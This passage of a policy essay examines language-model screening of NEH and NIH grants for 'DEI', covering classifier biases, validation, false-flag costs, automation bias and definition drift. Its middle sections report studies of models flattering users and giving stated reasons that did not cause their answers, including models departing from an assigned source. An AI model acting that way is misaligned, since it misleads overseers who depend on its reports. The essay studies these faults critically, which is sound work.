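Information about an author can change how a model assesses the same text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, with no author named or with a supposed author, such as "a person from China" or another AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

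When no author was named, the four models' ratings agreed closely, usually above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered the ratings of all four. Ratings from DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese, fell most, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. It rated one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the official position.

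The models were rating their agreement, not sorting texts into categories, and on most topics the shift was small. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in classification, where cues to a speaker's ethnicity changed some hate speech labels. An agency can reduce the risk by removing names, nationalities and institutions from a text before classifying it. This is harder when the author's background is part of the text, as it often is in a grant application or a student's article.

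Models may also lean towards the answer the user seems to want, as Judge McMahon suspected at the NEH. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces this sycophancy but can also mask it. A separate problem is a bias towards answering "yes". *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model could answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and also when asked whether Y is greater than X.

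Both effects would be easy to test on the NEH's grants. A tester could run the 1,162 descriptions with and without the phrase in Fox's second prompt about looking for DEI grants, and then ask the opposite question, whether each project is unrelated to DEI. Any grant for which the model answered yes to both questions would need a human reader.

### What a model's reason is worth

A written reason is useful as an explanation only if it contributed to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) offers a test. If replacing a step in the reasoning with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant. In the Albany case, one could change "Dutch colonial" to "old" in the grant description and ask the model again. If the label stayed "yes", the celebration of Dutch culture would not have produced it.

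*Would this change your answer?* describes a case in which a model's stated reason failed this kind of check. The model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's popularity, which sounds plausible, but experiments that varied the request pointed to a different cause.

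A model's reasoning can also justify an answer to a different question from the one it was asked. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a source they had to work from. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts on opposing sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in the output. GPT-4o tended to depart from the source without mentioning it. Someone who read Claude's reasoning but not the instruction to work from the source would have thought it responsible.

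A model's stated reasons can still be useful. OpenAI's method for refining moderation rules uses them to find ambiguous wording, and a reviewer can check a reason that quotes the passage behind a label. Tai and Li treat models' reasons as supplementary and rely on the document, the rule and the label, as a reviewer of flagged grants should.

### What better models fix

Newer and larger models have fewer of these faults. In tests by Weng and colleagues, harmless rewordings swayed three of the four cheaper models but had no effect on the larger GPT-5.6-sol beyond its normal variation between runs. Malik and colleagues also found larger models more robust to cues about the speaker. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote longer and clearer rules for one category, agreement with the human readers rose for most recent models but fell for Mistral 7B and another small model, which apparently could not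 handle the extra detail.

GPT-5.6-sol still gave different verdicts in 6.3% of comparisons between identical runs, which would be about 73 of 1,162 grants. Switching to the lenient policy changed 59% of its verdicts, but a model's verdicts should change when the rule changes.

A better model cannot remove disagreement about what a category covers. Nakamura and colleagues found that the 13 models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that had divided the students as on other texts. Subject specialists also disagreed more where the models did. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the ten texts per study that the models agreed on most, and 60% of the time on the ten that divided the models most. A future model might give each of these texts the same answer on every run, but that would not show that its answers followed the right reading of the rule, because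 people have not settled on one.

### A minimal validation procedure

An agency could check a classifier in a few weeks with the following steps.

1. **Write the definition.** It should say what counts, what does not, and what to do with mixed cases, such as a physics grant with one sentence on outreach. It should also allow the answer "cannot tell", and specify which documents the classifier will use.

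2. **Have two people label a sample.** They should work separately, with only the written definition and without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include items that the model flagged and items that it did not, both chosen at random. With 200 of each and five minutes per item, this would take about 67 hours of reading in total.

3. **Measure how well the two people agree.** If alpha is low, the definition needs work before anybody tests the model. Clearer rules raised the students' agreement on one category, about an adversary's domestic politics, from 0.27 to 0.64. For each disagreement, Tai and Li ask whether the model misapplied a clear rule, the reference label is wrong, the rule is unclear, or the case needs a new decision about what the category means. Only the third calls for better wording, and the last is a matter for whoever has authority over the criterion. The agency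 should then test the revised definition on fresh items, because it will naturally fit the ones that prompted the revision.

4. **Calculate error rates, overall and by group.** If 80 of 100 flagged grants really meet the criterion, precision is 80%, give or take about 8 points. With 25 grants on one subject or from one type of applicant, the margin is about 16 points, so smaller groups need extra sampling. If none of 100 unflagged items turns out to meet the criterion, up to about 3% of the rest still might. The agency can report borderline items as a range, counting them all as correct flags and then all as errors, as Scott Alexander's estimate for the Senate's science list allowed.

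5. **Run it again.** The agency should repeat the same prompt at least three times, try a few rewordings with the same meaning, and run a second model. Items whose label changes should go to a person who reads the whole file. This is a cheap way to find hard cases, but it will miss errors that all the models share.

6. **Fix the model version.** The agency should record the exact version, prompt and settings, and use no others for real decisions. A provider's update can change the answers even if the prompt stays the same. Tai and Li found that some improvements to a rulebook worked with both of the models they tried, while others helped only one, so a new version needs a new test.

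## What false flags cost

Suppose an agency's classifier has done well in testing, with 95% recall and 95% specificity. The agency runs it on 40,000 documents, of which 2%, or 800, meet the criterion. The classifier flags 760 of the 800. It also flags 5% of the other 39,200, or 1,960 documents. Only about 28% of its 2,720 flags are correct.

If 10% of the documents meet the criterion, the same classifier looks much better:

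| | 2% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that meet the criterion | 800 | 4,000 |
| Correct flags | 760 | 3,800 |
| Wrong flags | 1,960 | 1,800 |
| Missed documents | 40 | 200 |
| Precision | 28% | 68% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes between 2% and 10% prevalence, but at 10% there are five times as many correct ones. If an agency tests the classifier on a sample in which half the documents meet the criterion, it will measure 95% precision, and officials may expect the same when they screen everything. To get 90% precision at 2% prevalence, they would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

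A definition of "DEI" that covers only programmes that discriminate unlawfully is easier for officials to defend than one that covers everything "equity-related". But far fewer grants will meet the narrower definition, so a larger share of the flags will be wrong unless the classifier also improves.

### When to act on a flag

Whether 28% is good enough depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Call the cost of acting on a wrong flag C_fp and the cost of ignoring a correct one C_fn, and let p be the probability that a flag is right. If the agency acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when

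(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn, which is the same as p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a wrong cancellation is nine times as bad as a miss, the agency should cancel only when it is at least 90% sure the cancellation is correct. The threshold falls to 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad. An agency that cancels everything the classifier flags at 28% precision is therefore acting as if a miss were at least 2.6 times as bad as a wrong cancellation.

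Precision is an average over all flags, and some flags are much more likely to be correct than others. An agency might be nearly certain that a grant for diversity training meets the criterion and have no idea whether a grant for a museum does. How certain the agency needs to be also depends on the action it plans to take. A weak flag can justify a letter asking the grantee a question, because the letter is a small burden, but it would not justify cancelling the grant.

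The obvious low-effort response to a flag is to have someone read the file. At half an hour each, the 2,720 flagged files would take 1,360 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for all 40,000. This saving is the best practical argument for screening. But to raise precision from 28% to 90%, reviewers would have to clear about 96% of the wrong flags without clearing any correct ones. If they cleared only half of the wrong flags, precision would be 44%.

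### How well people correct a machine

Experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often fall well short of 96%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had invented the ratings, so the drop may differ in hospitals.

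Training people in AI doesn't necessarily stop its errors from misleading them. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT about made-up cases. Those given answers with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those given error-free answers.

The evidence is more mixed for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, and the effect was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. *Man and machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations only 70% of the time. A grants officer who has worked in a field for years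 may therefore be a better check than the radiologists were.

Disagreeing with a flag also has to be practical for reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the experiment closest to checking an agency's flags, people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experiment had 2,784 participants, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected less. Paying people for accuracy did not help. The effect of time pressure is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites some studies in which people under pressure relied on the machine more and others in which they relied on it less.

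An agency can easily build the extra work into its procedures by accident. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that gives caseworkers recommendations but officially leaves the decision to them. A participant from a civil society group pointed out that caseworkers might have to justify any departure from the recommendation in a written report, which quality-control staff would then check. This was a concern, not a measured effect. A simple remedy would be to require a written reason for accepting a flag as well as for rejecting one.

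Reviewers also need information that the software lacks. Some judges do better than the risk tools they use, and researchers found that details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, helped predict these judges' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection in which caseworkers reduced the extra investigations of Hispanic families that the algorithm alone would have caused. The caseworkers could learn about a family from sources other than a score. McDonald and Wolfson at the NEH worked from a spreadsheet and had no authority to save the grants it marked as DEI.

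Reviewers are least likely to catch a slant that runs through all the flags, because each flag may look reasonable by itself. In a study by the EU Policy Lab (2025), bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI advice, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice that the classifier flags studies of one group far more often than studies of another, so somebody also has to check the totals for each group.

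### Lost income and interrupted work

Most of the evidence on harm covers all the grants the Trump administration cancelled, including some it cut to punish a whole university. It therefore shows the harm from cancellations in general, and a false flag that leads to a cancellation does at least as much harm.

Some NEH grantees had given up other income to take the money. McMahon recounts that Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had to take leave from teaching to receive her $60,000 fellowship, and lost the rest of the money three months into the grant year. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian at Lehman College, said his grant barred him from teaching or other major work, which left him without other income. Lee Jasperse lost a whole fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from the NEH.

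Getting the money back later does not undo all of this. The best measurement, from before 2025, is in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024), which studied laboratories whose main NIH grant was renewed, but sometimes late. If a laboratory had only one such grant and the gap lasted more than 30 days, its staff became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. About half of those people seem to have left the country for good. Staff who kept working in the US earned 20% less than staff of laboratories with no gap.

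Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers suffered most, while the professors who ran the laboratories did not lose their jobs. Laboratories with several grants showed no effect, because they could pay people from another grant. Funding gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that most of the harm happens in the first weeks. Freezing a grant while staff check a flag may therefore harm a small laboratory nearly as much as cancelling the grant.

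Many of the 2025 gaps lasted far longer. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that by August 2026 court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of nearly 5,800 NIH grants that the government had ended, frozen or disrupted, but universities had already laid off staff. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site STAT, 35% got all their funding back after the cuts, 26% got some and 27% got none, according to Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026). The Partnership to End Addiction reports that more than a quarter had laid off lab members and more than two in five had cancelled planned research.

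Withdrawing a grant from a clinical trial also affects patients who have already taken risks to join. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations disrupt hundreds of clinical trials* describes a study of 11,008 NIH-funded trials that were under way between February and August 2025. NIH withdrew funding from 383 of them (3.5%), which had more than 74,000 participants. Infectious disease trials lost funding most often, at a rate of over 14%, according to Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025). Some of the trials may have continued with other money, and the study did not measure harm to patients. But a trial that stops early may be unable to answer its question, and its participants would then have taken those risks for nothing.

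### What the government saved

Cancelling grants saved some money, but less than the announced totals suggest. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a deposition in which a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether DOGE had reduced the federal deficit. He answered, "No, we didn't." ChatGPT had flagged the air-conditioning grant to the High Point Museum in North Carolina. The museum, which had already begun the work, recovered about 70% of the award under the grant's termination clause, so the government saved about $105,000 at most.

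NIH withdrew $2.45 billion from 2,291 grants between February and August 2025, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Ginexi, a former NIH official, put the amount still lost in April 2026 at over $450 million in testimony to a House committee (*Ginexi Written Testimony*, 2026). The two counts cover different sets of grants, but together they suggest that most of the money was restored.

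The health department says it is moving money to "the most meritorious science", which is a better defence than deficit reduction. If NIH spends the money on another study, science loses only the difference in value between the two studies. But researchers had already spent about half of the money in the cancelled grants. The other half could have paid to finish their studies, whereas a replacement has to start from nothing. The cancelled grants had already produced more than 14,000 publications, so Oliveira and colleagues go too far in thinking the money already spent was probably wasted.

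No public total seems to exist for either side's staff time and legal costs. The $3.5 million that the government paid to conservative groups over the IRS lists is one of the few known figures, and it excludes the hours officials spent on the dispute. The Wall Street Journal reports that researchers are also writing more applications to improve their chances, which adds to reviewers' work.

### Who bears the cost

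Screening for a topic affects some subjects much more than others, even when their grants contain the same vocabulary. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 55,302 NIH awards that were active when Trump took office. After the researchers adjusted for the number of politically sensitive words in each award, the institute that funded it and the type of award, NIH ended awards that named sexual and gender minorities 37.8 percentage points more often than others. A researcher in this field could not have avoided the extra risk just by removing listed words from a grant.

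The people who study a group often belong to it. Researchers at the University of California San Diego surveyed 941 scientists whose grants NIH had ended, about half of those they invited. *National Institutes of Health Grant Terminations Disproportionately Impact Minority Scientists* (2026) reports that 60% of those who lost grants over gender identity were themselves sexual or gender minorities. Women from racial minorities had nearly three times the odds of white men of losing a grant for "equity" reasons. Because the survey included only scientists who had lost grants, these figures compare the reasons for the losses, not how likely each group was to lose a grant.

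Oliveira and colleagues found that women led 46% of the grants NIH ended and about 60% of those held by assistant professors. Without the same figures for all NIH grants, one can't tell whether NIH cut women's grants more often. But women had 58% of their money unspent when NIH stopped it, compared with 48% for men, so they lost more of the work they had planned.

An agency can also flag a programme correctly and still end work unrelated to the criterion. NIH's FIRST programme helped 18 institutions hire diverse groups of early-career scientists, so it is DEI on almost any reading. Lockridge, Martell and colleagues (2026) report in *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations* that NIH ended all the programme's awards, whatever the scientists studied, which included Alzheimer's disease and tracking disease through wastewater. One of the scientists told interviewers,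 "I've stopped collaborating a lot."

### People nobody flagged

Screening also affects people who change their behaviour to avoid a flag. SciOPS, a research panel at Arizona State University, surveyed 280 randomly sampled scientists, and 55% said they had edited keywords in research proposals. More than a third had abandoned plans for at least one research topic, and 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public, according to The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*.

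Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* covers a larger group, with 4,003 responses in late 2025. One in five respondents had avoided a research topic because of state laws or policies, and the share was 29% in states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender. But the survey went to about 225,000 addresses and only 3% responded. People who were angry about the laws were probably more likely to answer, so 20% may be well above the true figure. Even if nobody else had avoided a topic, about 800 researchers had.

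Foreign academics seem to have been especially cautious. In a Times Higher Education poll at the end of April 2025, weeks after the visa programme began, 78% of non-citizen academics in the US said they were refraining from social media. Investigators wrote reports on only about 200 people under that programme, so probably many times more people refrained than officials examined closely.

Neither C_fp nor the error rates in the table include these losses, because no flag occurred. Supporters can reply that some of this is the policy working as intended. A government may decline to fund a topic, and a scientist who then chooses another one has lost nothing the government owed. This is a fair answer for topics that clearly fall under the criterion, but not for a scientist who drops a study of women's heart disease because "women" was on a leaked list, or a student who stops posting about a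 war.

### What a miss costs

Supporters of screening think that critics underestimate C_fn. If a grant pays for a hiring scheme that rejects people because of their race, a miss also harms people, who may never learn why they were rejected. Opponents of programmes like FIRST accuse them of putting diversity ahead of research excellence, a claim that Lockridge and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Someone who believes it would think that each missed programme gives jobs to the wrong people.

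Voters also lose out if officials miss most of what a president promised to stop funding, because the election then changes less than it should. Misses may also encourage grantees to rename their programmes once they learn that others have survived under new names. The argument is stronger still for visas, because if a missed case could be someone who goes on to commit violence, C_fn is very large and it can be rational to act on a flag that is probably wrong.

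The size of C_fn also depends on whether officials can correct a miss later. Grants usually end after a few years, and NIH staff review continuing awards every year before releasing more money, so an agency can catch a missed grant at the next review. A wrong cancellation is harder to reverse, as the study of funding gaps shows. This favours a high threshold for ordinary grants. The argument from violence also applies only if the classifier looks for signs of violence, and in Öztürk's case officials acted on an article about divestment.

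### Whether "false positive" means anything here

One objection is that this arithmetic assumes a particular definition of "DEI" when nobody has settled what the term covers. Under a broader definition, many of the 1,960 wrong flags in the first example could count as correct, but the grantees would be no better off.

The objection is valid for precision and for any claim that a given number of cancellations were mistakes, but it does not change the harm a cancellation causes. A patient in an abandoned trial and a technician without a salary lose as much whether the flag was right or wrong. The definition determines only whether officials can count a benefit against that loss. An agency that disagrees with its critics about the definition can weigh losses against benefits under both definitions and see whether its decision changes.

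Some flags are also wrong under every proposed definition of DEI. ChatGPT assessed 11 NEH grants for heating and cooling equipment and flagged two, connecting High Point's grant to "greater access to diverse audiences" and one for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont to environmental sustainability. It is hard to think of a definition of DEI that covers these two but not the other nine. An auditor could find such inconsistencies without defining DEI, by comparing the answers for similar grants.

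The unequal burden on researchers who study gender identity is a separate problem from false flags. These researchers object to the criterion, and if it covers their subject, most of the flags on their work were correct. A more accurate classifier would then leave the burden unchanged or increase it.

Self-censorship gets worse when there is no agreed definition of what an agency will not fund. A researcher who knows the exact rule can avoid only the work it excludes, while one who has to guess from leaked word lists will probably also avoid work the agency would fund.

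## How definitions change when software applies them

When a researcher guesses at a rule from leaked word lists, the rule may also be changing. Definition drift occurs when what a category covers in practice changes but its official name or wording does not. Officials can cause it unintentionally in at least six ways. Much of the evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), because it publishes a summary of every grant each year and outsiders can compare the versions.

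### From purpose to vocabulary

An official who applies Order 14151's phrase "to provide or advance" DEI has to work out what a project is for. Software can detect what a project mentions much more easily than what it is for. If officials judge projects by what they mention instead of their purpose, they have changed the criterion.

In court filings from July 2026, NIH tied some of its cancellations to particular phrases. According to Higher Ed Dive, it ended an $800,000 grant to the University of California, San Francisco, for a study of how discrimination affects the health of older gay men, because the title contained "structural racism". The university also lost nearly $200,000 for research on dementia among Black women because of the same term. Like "vaccine hesitancy", the phrase shows what a study examines, not what the researcher believes. "Workforce diversity" was a better guide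 to a project's aims. NIH ended a grant of about $256,000 to the Irvine campus over that phrase, and the project did aim to recruit and retain minority students in science.

NIH has since tried to return to judging projects by their purpose. In December 2025 it issued *Reviewing Grants for Priority Alignment*, which requires staff to read every flagged project and link any objection to a published priority. The document allows research on a racial or sexual minority if there is a scientific reason for it.

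Staff do not seem to have applied the guidance that way everywhere. A programme director at one NIH institute told Government Executive (2026) that staff had to certify that grant documents did not contain words identified by a "text analysis tool". Jeremy Berg, in the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, recounts a meeting at which a programme officer asked NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, whether he knew that staff were telling applicants to remove words. Bhattacharya answered, "That's against my orders. There is no banned word list." Both accounts may be accurate, since a busy official can check in seconds that a word is gone but has to read the grant documents to judge a project's purpose.

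### What the model fills in

Fox left "DEI" undefined in his prompt, in effect delegating the definition to ChatGPT. Judge McMahon's opinion in the Southern District of New York gives the example of a book on American women in Paris, from the art students of the 1890s to the revolts of 1968. ChatGPT classified it as DEI, apparently because it was about women, though McMahon had to infer that reason.

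A written definition leaves less for the model to interpret. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) reports how three models classified the same texts under different definitions. One text described a protest by about a dozen people outside a high school, who wanted a school board member to resign. Under the definition from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, a demonstration needs at least three participants, and all three models included the event. Under a rival database's definition it needs at least 50, and all three excluded the event, citing that minimum. An official who disagreed with that result would know which clause to change.

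The models were less reliable on definitions of an assassination. One definition was a stricter version of another, so every text that met the strict definition also met the looser one. Yet each model rejected under the looser definition between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts it accepted under the strict one, so it must have misapplied at least one definition to each of those texts.

No definition covers every case in advance, however, as Chance and Chang point out. If an agency defined DEI as preferential treatment by race, the model would still have to decide whether the definition covers a mentoring scheme that is open to everybody but advertised mainly to Black students. The agency can leave fewer of these decisions to the model by adding a rule whenever such a case turns up, as a court does with precedents.

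### A wider net

Adam Wolfson, who ran the NEH's grant programmes, testified that he first understood the review to be about DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear that "it wasn't just grants related to DEI", but any that did not fit the new administration's priorities. Software may have contributed to this expansion, since a second or third pass through a spreadsheet takes almost no effort.

The NEH is weak evidence for that explanation, because DOGE was already planning to cut Biden-era grants in general before Fox ran his prompt.

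NIH fits the explanation better. In the spring of 2025 its staff were looking for DEI. The December guidance requires them to scan every new award and ongoing project before releasing money, and to look also for weakly justified foreign awards and "overtly political" projects. After renegotiating a grant, they must scan it again. Xie and colleagues followed 37,790 NIH awards that continued from the 2024 fiscal year into 2025. One person spending half an hour reading each would need more than nine working years. NIH has many staff, who already review continuing awards every year, so it could have managed without the software, but the work would have taken a lot of time from their other duties.

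Expanding a definition counts as definition drift only if the label stays the same. NIH published its wider priorities in August 2025 and withdrew the earlier statement, so researchers could look up what had changed. This was an ordinary policy change, which people can support or oppose.

### The same rule, a new model

An agency that replaces its model or edits its prompt can change who is flagged without rewriting the rule. For example, the two differently worded prompts in Fox's file would probably have produced different lists.

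*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares how recent models label social media posts under the same written policy. Most labels stayed the same from one model to another, but the differences were systematic. Gemini 3.5 labelled many posts as merely "rude" that Google's Gemma 4 had labelled as intolerance or threats, and it labelled a few of them safe. More labels changed between Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6. On a platform that removes intolerant posts and leaves rude ones up, switching from Gemma 4 to Gemini 3.5 would have relaxed the rule for a whole class of posts.

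The definition a model applies may also change without the agency doing anything. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of a set of test questions and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. A single model's treatment of a single category also varied over time. Refusing to answer is different from classifying a document, but a user of either service would have had no notice of the change.

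If the share of flagged grants rises from 10% to 15% in a year, either the applications or the classifier may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell these two causes apart when one model scores the output of another system. In the tests, the researchers either replaced the scoring model with a smaller one or kept the model and gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to penalise every error and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. An agency's staff could easily tighten a prompt in this way without thinking of it as a change of policy. To catch such changes, an agency could keep a few hundred old grants and reclassify them every month. If their labels change, the classifier is the cause, because the grants are the same.

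### Earlier flags as the new standard

NIH's screening tool looks for terms "found to be associated with" grants that do not fit the agency's priorities. Xie and colleagues quote a class action that researchers filed against NIH in September 2026, which alleges that NIH built the tool from words that appeared frequently in the grants it ended in 2025. Xie and colleagues have not seen the underlying database.

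If NIH built its list of terms from grants it had already cancelled, the first round of flags has become the definition for the next, and its mistakes carry over. Xie and colleagues cite work by Jaramillo and Harkness on the doctoral fellowships that NIH cancelled. Keywords flagged about half of them, and a manual review judged most not to be about DEI or particular populations. A list built from those cancellations would include vocabulary from unrelated research, so new proposals that use it would be flagged too. NIH could limit this by comparing the cancelled grants with those it kept, and by dropping terms that reviewers usually clear. The December guidance has no instruction for staff to report such terms.

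The National Science Foundation told the court that it had based its word list on the 2024 report by Senator Cruz's staff, the source of the spreadsheet that included the mint plants. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economists' papers, uses 197 flagged terms drawn from that report and from lists that circulated among agencies. It found 130 of them in the report's appendix, and another 19 overlapped with an entry there. A list that Senate staff wrote to support a political accusation therefore supplied most of the vocabulary that researchers came to regard as forbidden.

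An NIH programme director told Government Executive that employees had not received the tool's list of terms, so some had compiled their own from ones that had caused problems before. Staff could then warn applicants about a word that the tool had flagged only once, perhaps by accident.

### Applicants change their words

People who know or guess the flagged words will stop using them. Xie and colleagues measured this with a list of 235 terms that NIH's tool reportedly checks for. Of 5,461 continuing awards whose 2024 summary contained at least one term, 39.7% had a 2025 summary that contained none. The year before, only 4 of 5,242 summaries had lost all their listed terms. The edits took meaning into account, since phrases such as "a minority of cells" usually remained.

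Award titles normally stay the same from year to year, but Berg noticed the same pattern in 777 of them. Xie's reviewers compared the two versions of 70 summaries that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic population. In 49, the edit had also changed an aim or another part of the study concerning that population, while in 20 it had changed only the wording.

It is harder to tell whether the research itself changed. Among clinical trials linked to summaries that had dropped a population's name, 4.5% had stopped by September 2026, compared with 2.5% where the summary was unchanged, a difference that could be due to chance. In its December guidance, NIH insists that renegotiating a grant means more than "changing words", and a researcher who ignores the new terms can lose the grant. The edited summaries may therefore describe altered studies or the same studies in approved language, and screening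 only the text cannot show which.

These edits distorted a second category, minority health research, which nobody had set out to change. NIH uses software to sort its awards into more than 300 spending categories and reports the totals to Congress. Among continuing projects in the minority health category, 99.4% stayed in it if their summary was unchanged, but only 15.7% did if the summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The reviewers examined a random 50 of the projects that had lost the category and judged that 42 had met its definition the year before.

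NIH's published spending on minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in a year. In the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of the fall came from projects that continued but lost the category after such an edit. Members of Congress who read the total would see a cut in research, but part of the fall came from changes in how researchers described projects that NIH still funded.

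Researchers have changed their wording in response to political scrutiny before. In 2003, members of Congress challenged NIH grants on sexual behaviour and HIV. NIH reviewed the grants and cancelled none, but about half of the researchers Joanna Kempner later surveyed had removed "red flag" words from their titles and summaries, and 17% had dropped studies.

Rewording does not always save a grant. Andrea Rosso of the University of Pittsburgh was studying whether structural racism raises the risk of dementia among African Americans. Knott (2026), in *Researchers Accuse NIH of Viewpoint Discrimination in New Class Action Lawsuit*, reports that Rosso offered to remove the phrase "structural racism", but NIH cancelled the nearly $10 million grant in its final year. The problem was Rosso's topic, which a reader would have recognized under any wording.

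### GrantCheck

Universities have begun to automate the rewording. UMass Chan Medical School built GrantCheck, which Shi, Oztekin and colleagues describe in *GrantCheck* as a way to protect research from delays over language. A researcher uploads a draft, and a keyword search checks it for 238 terms, most of them from the Senate staff's appendix. The school added "vaccine hesitancy" and "vaccine uptake" because of recent cancellations. A language model then proposes a substitute for each match, and the search checks the proposal in case the model has reintroduced a listed term.

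Users liked "broad representation" as a replacement for "diversity" and "fair access" as a replacement for "equity", but they were less impressed when the tool changed "women's health" to "midwifery health". Within a month of the launch, 128 people had asked for access.

In a test on only five documents, GrantCheck handled 16 of 22 dictionary terms correctly and flagged no words outside the dictionary. GPT-4o found nine of the terms and flagged 11 words outside the dictionary. GrantCheck flags listed terms even in harmless uses, because its developers believed that a word's presence alone could hold up a proposal. They had no access to the agencies' real criteria, so the test cannot show whether a cleared proposal is safe.

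"Fair access" means roughly what "equity" meant in many of these proposals, so an agency learns little about a project from the revised text. Officials who notice the substitution may add "fair access" to the next list, and researchers will then need another phrase. Texas State's prompt for rewriting course descriptions could start a similar cycle.

NIH staff may ask an applicant to replace "health equity" with a specific, measurable difference in health, which is reasonable because it makes the proposal more precise. But GrantCheck's substitutes are no more precise than the words they replace, and a screen that checks only for the old words would accept them.

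### A hundred reviewers or one prompt

Defenders of software can point out that human officials also change definitions as they apply them. IRS staff, who used no language model, went through six versions of their screening criteria in just over two years, and specialists rewrote one version without approval.

Research on people who grade the output of language models suggests that such drift is normal. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" after watching developers revise their standards while grading. The developers also graded inconsistently. Although they needed criteria to judge the outputs, they worked out what they cared about by judging them. The paper compares them to teachers who update a marking scheme when they see which mistakes students make.

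Some of this change is learning. An official who has read fifty grants will understand "DEI" better than one who has read none. But people may also be adjusting to the particular examples they read. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about its own participants, whose criteria shifted even when they had written them down beforehand, and about language models, which did something similar. A definition that officials wrote after reading fifty museum grants might work badly for medical research. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building scoring rules from examples, adds that the rules have to become more complex as the material becomes more varied.

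A fixed prompt avoids part of the problem because every file gets the same instruction, while each of a hundred reviewers might start to apply the definition differently during the week. Software is therefore often more stable, provided that the agency publishes its definition, freezes the model and logs every change.

Without a published definition, an agency can consistently apply a meaning that nobody has approved, as may well have happened with Fox's prompt. Publishing the definition does make it easier for applicants to adapt. They can adapt to a word list by changing only their wording, but if the definition describes conduct, as the one in Trump's order on contractors does, they have to change their conduct, which is what officials want.

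The agency can freeze a model only if it controls it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that users of a company's online model may be unable to recover an old version. The agency can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that such models often match commercial ones at classifying political texts, so the agency would usually give up little accuracy.

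The log should record each change to the prompt, the model or the list of examples, who approved it and why. Officials could still widen a category, but they would have to document the change.

Even under these conditions, a fixed prompt can be consistently wrong. Human reviewers make different mistakes, so one might approve a good proposal that another rejects, whereas a faulty prompt rejects every proposal of that kind. But a prompt is easier to repair, because the agency can correct the wording once, rerun all the earlier files and reopen those whose labels change. Rerunning the NEH's 1,162 descriptions would take minutes.

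## Contesting a flag: reasons, records and courts

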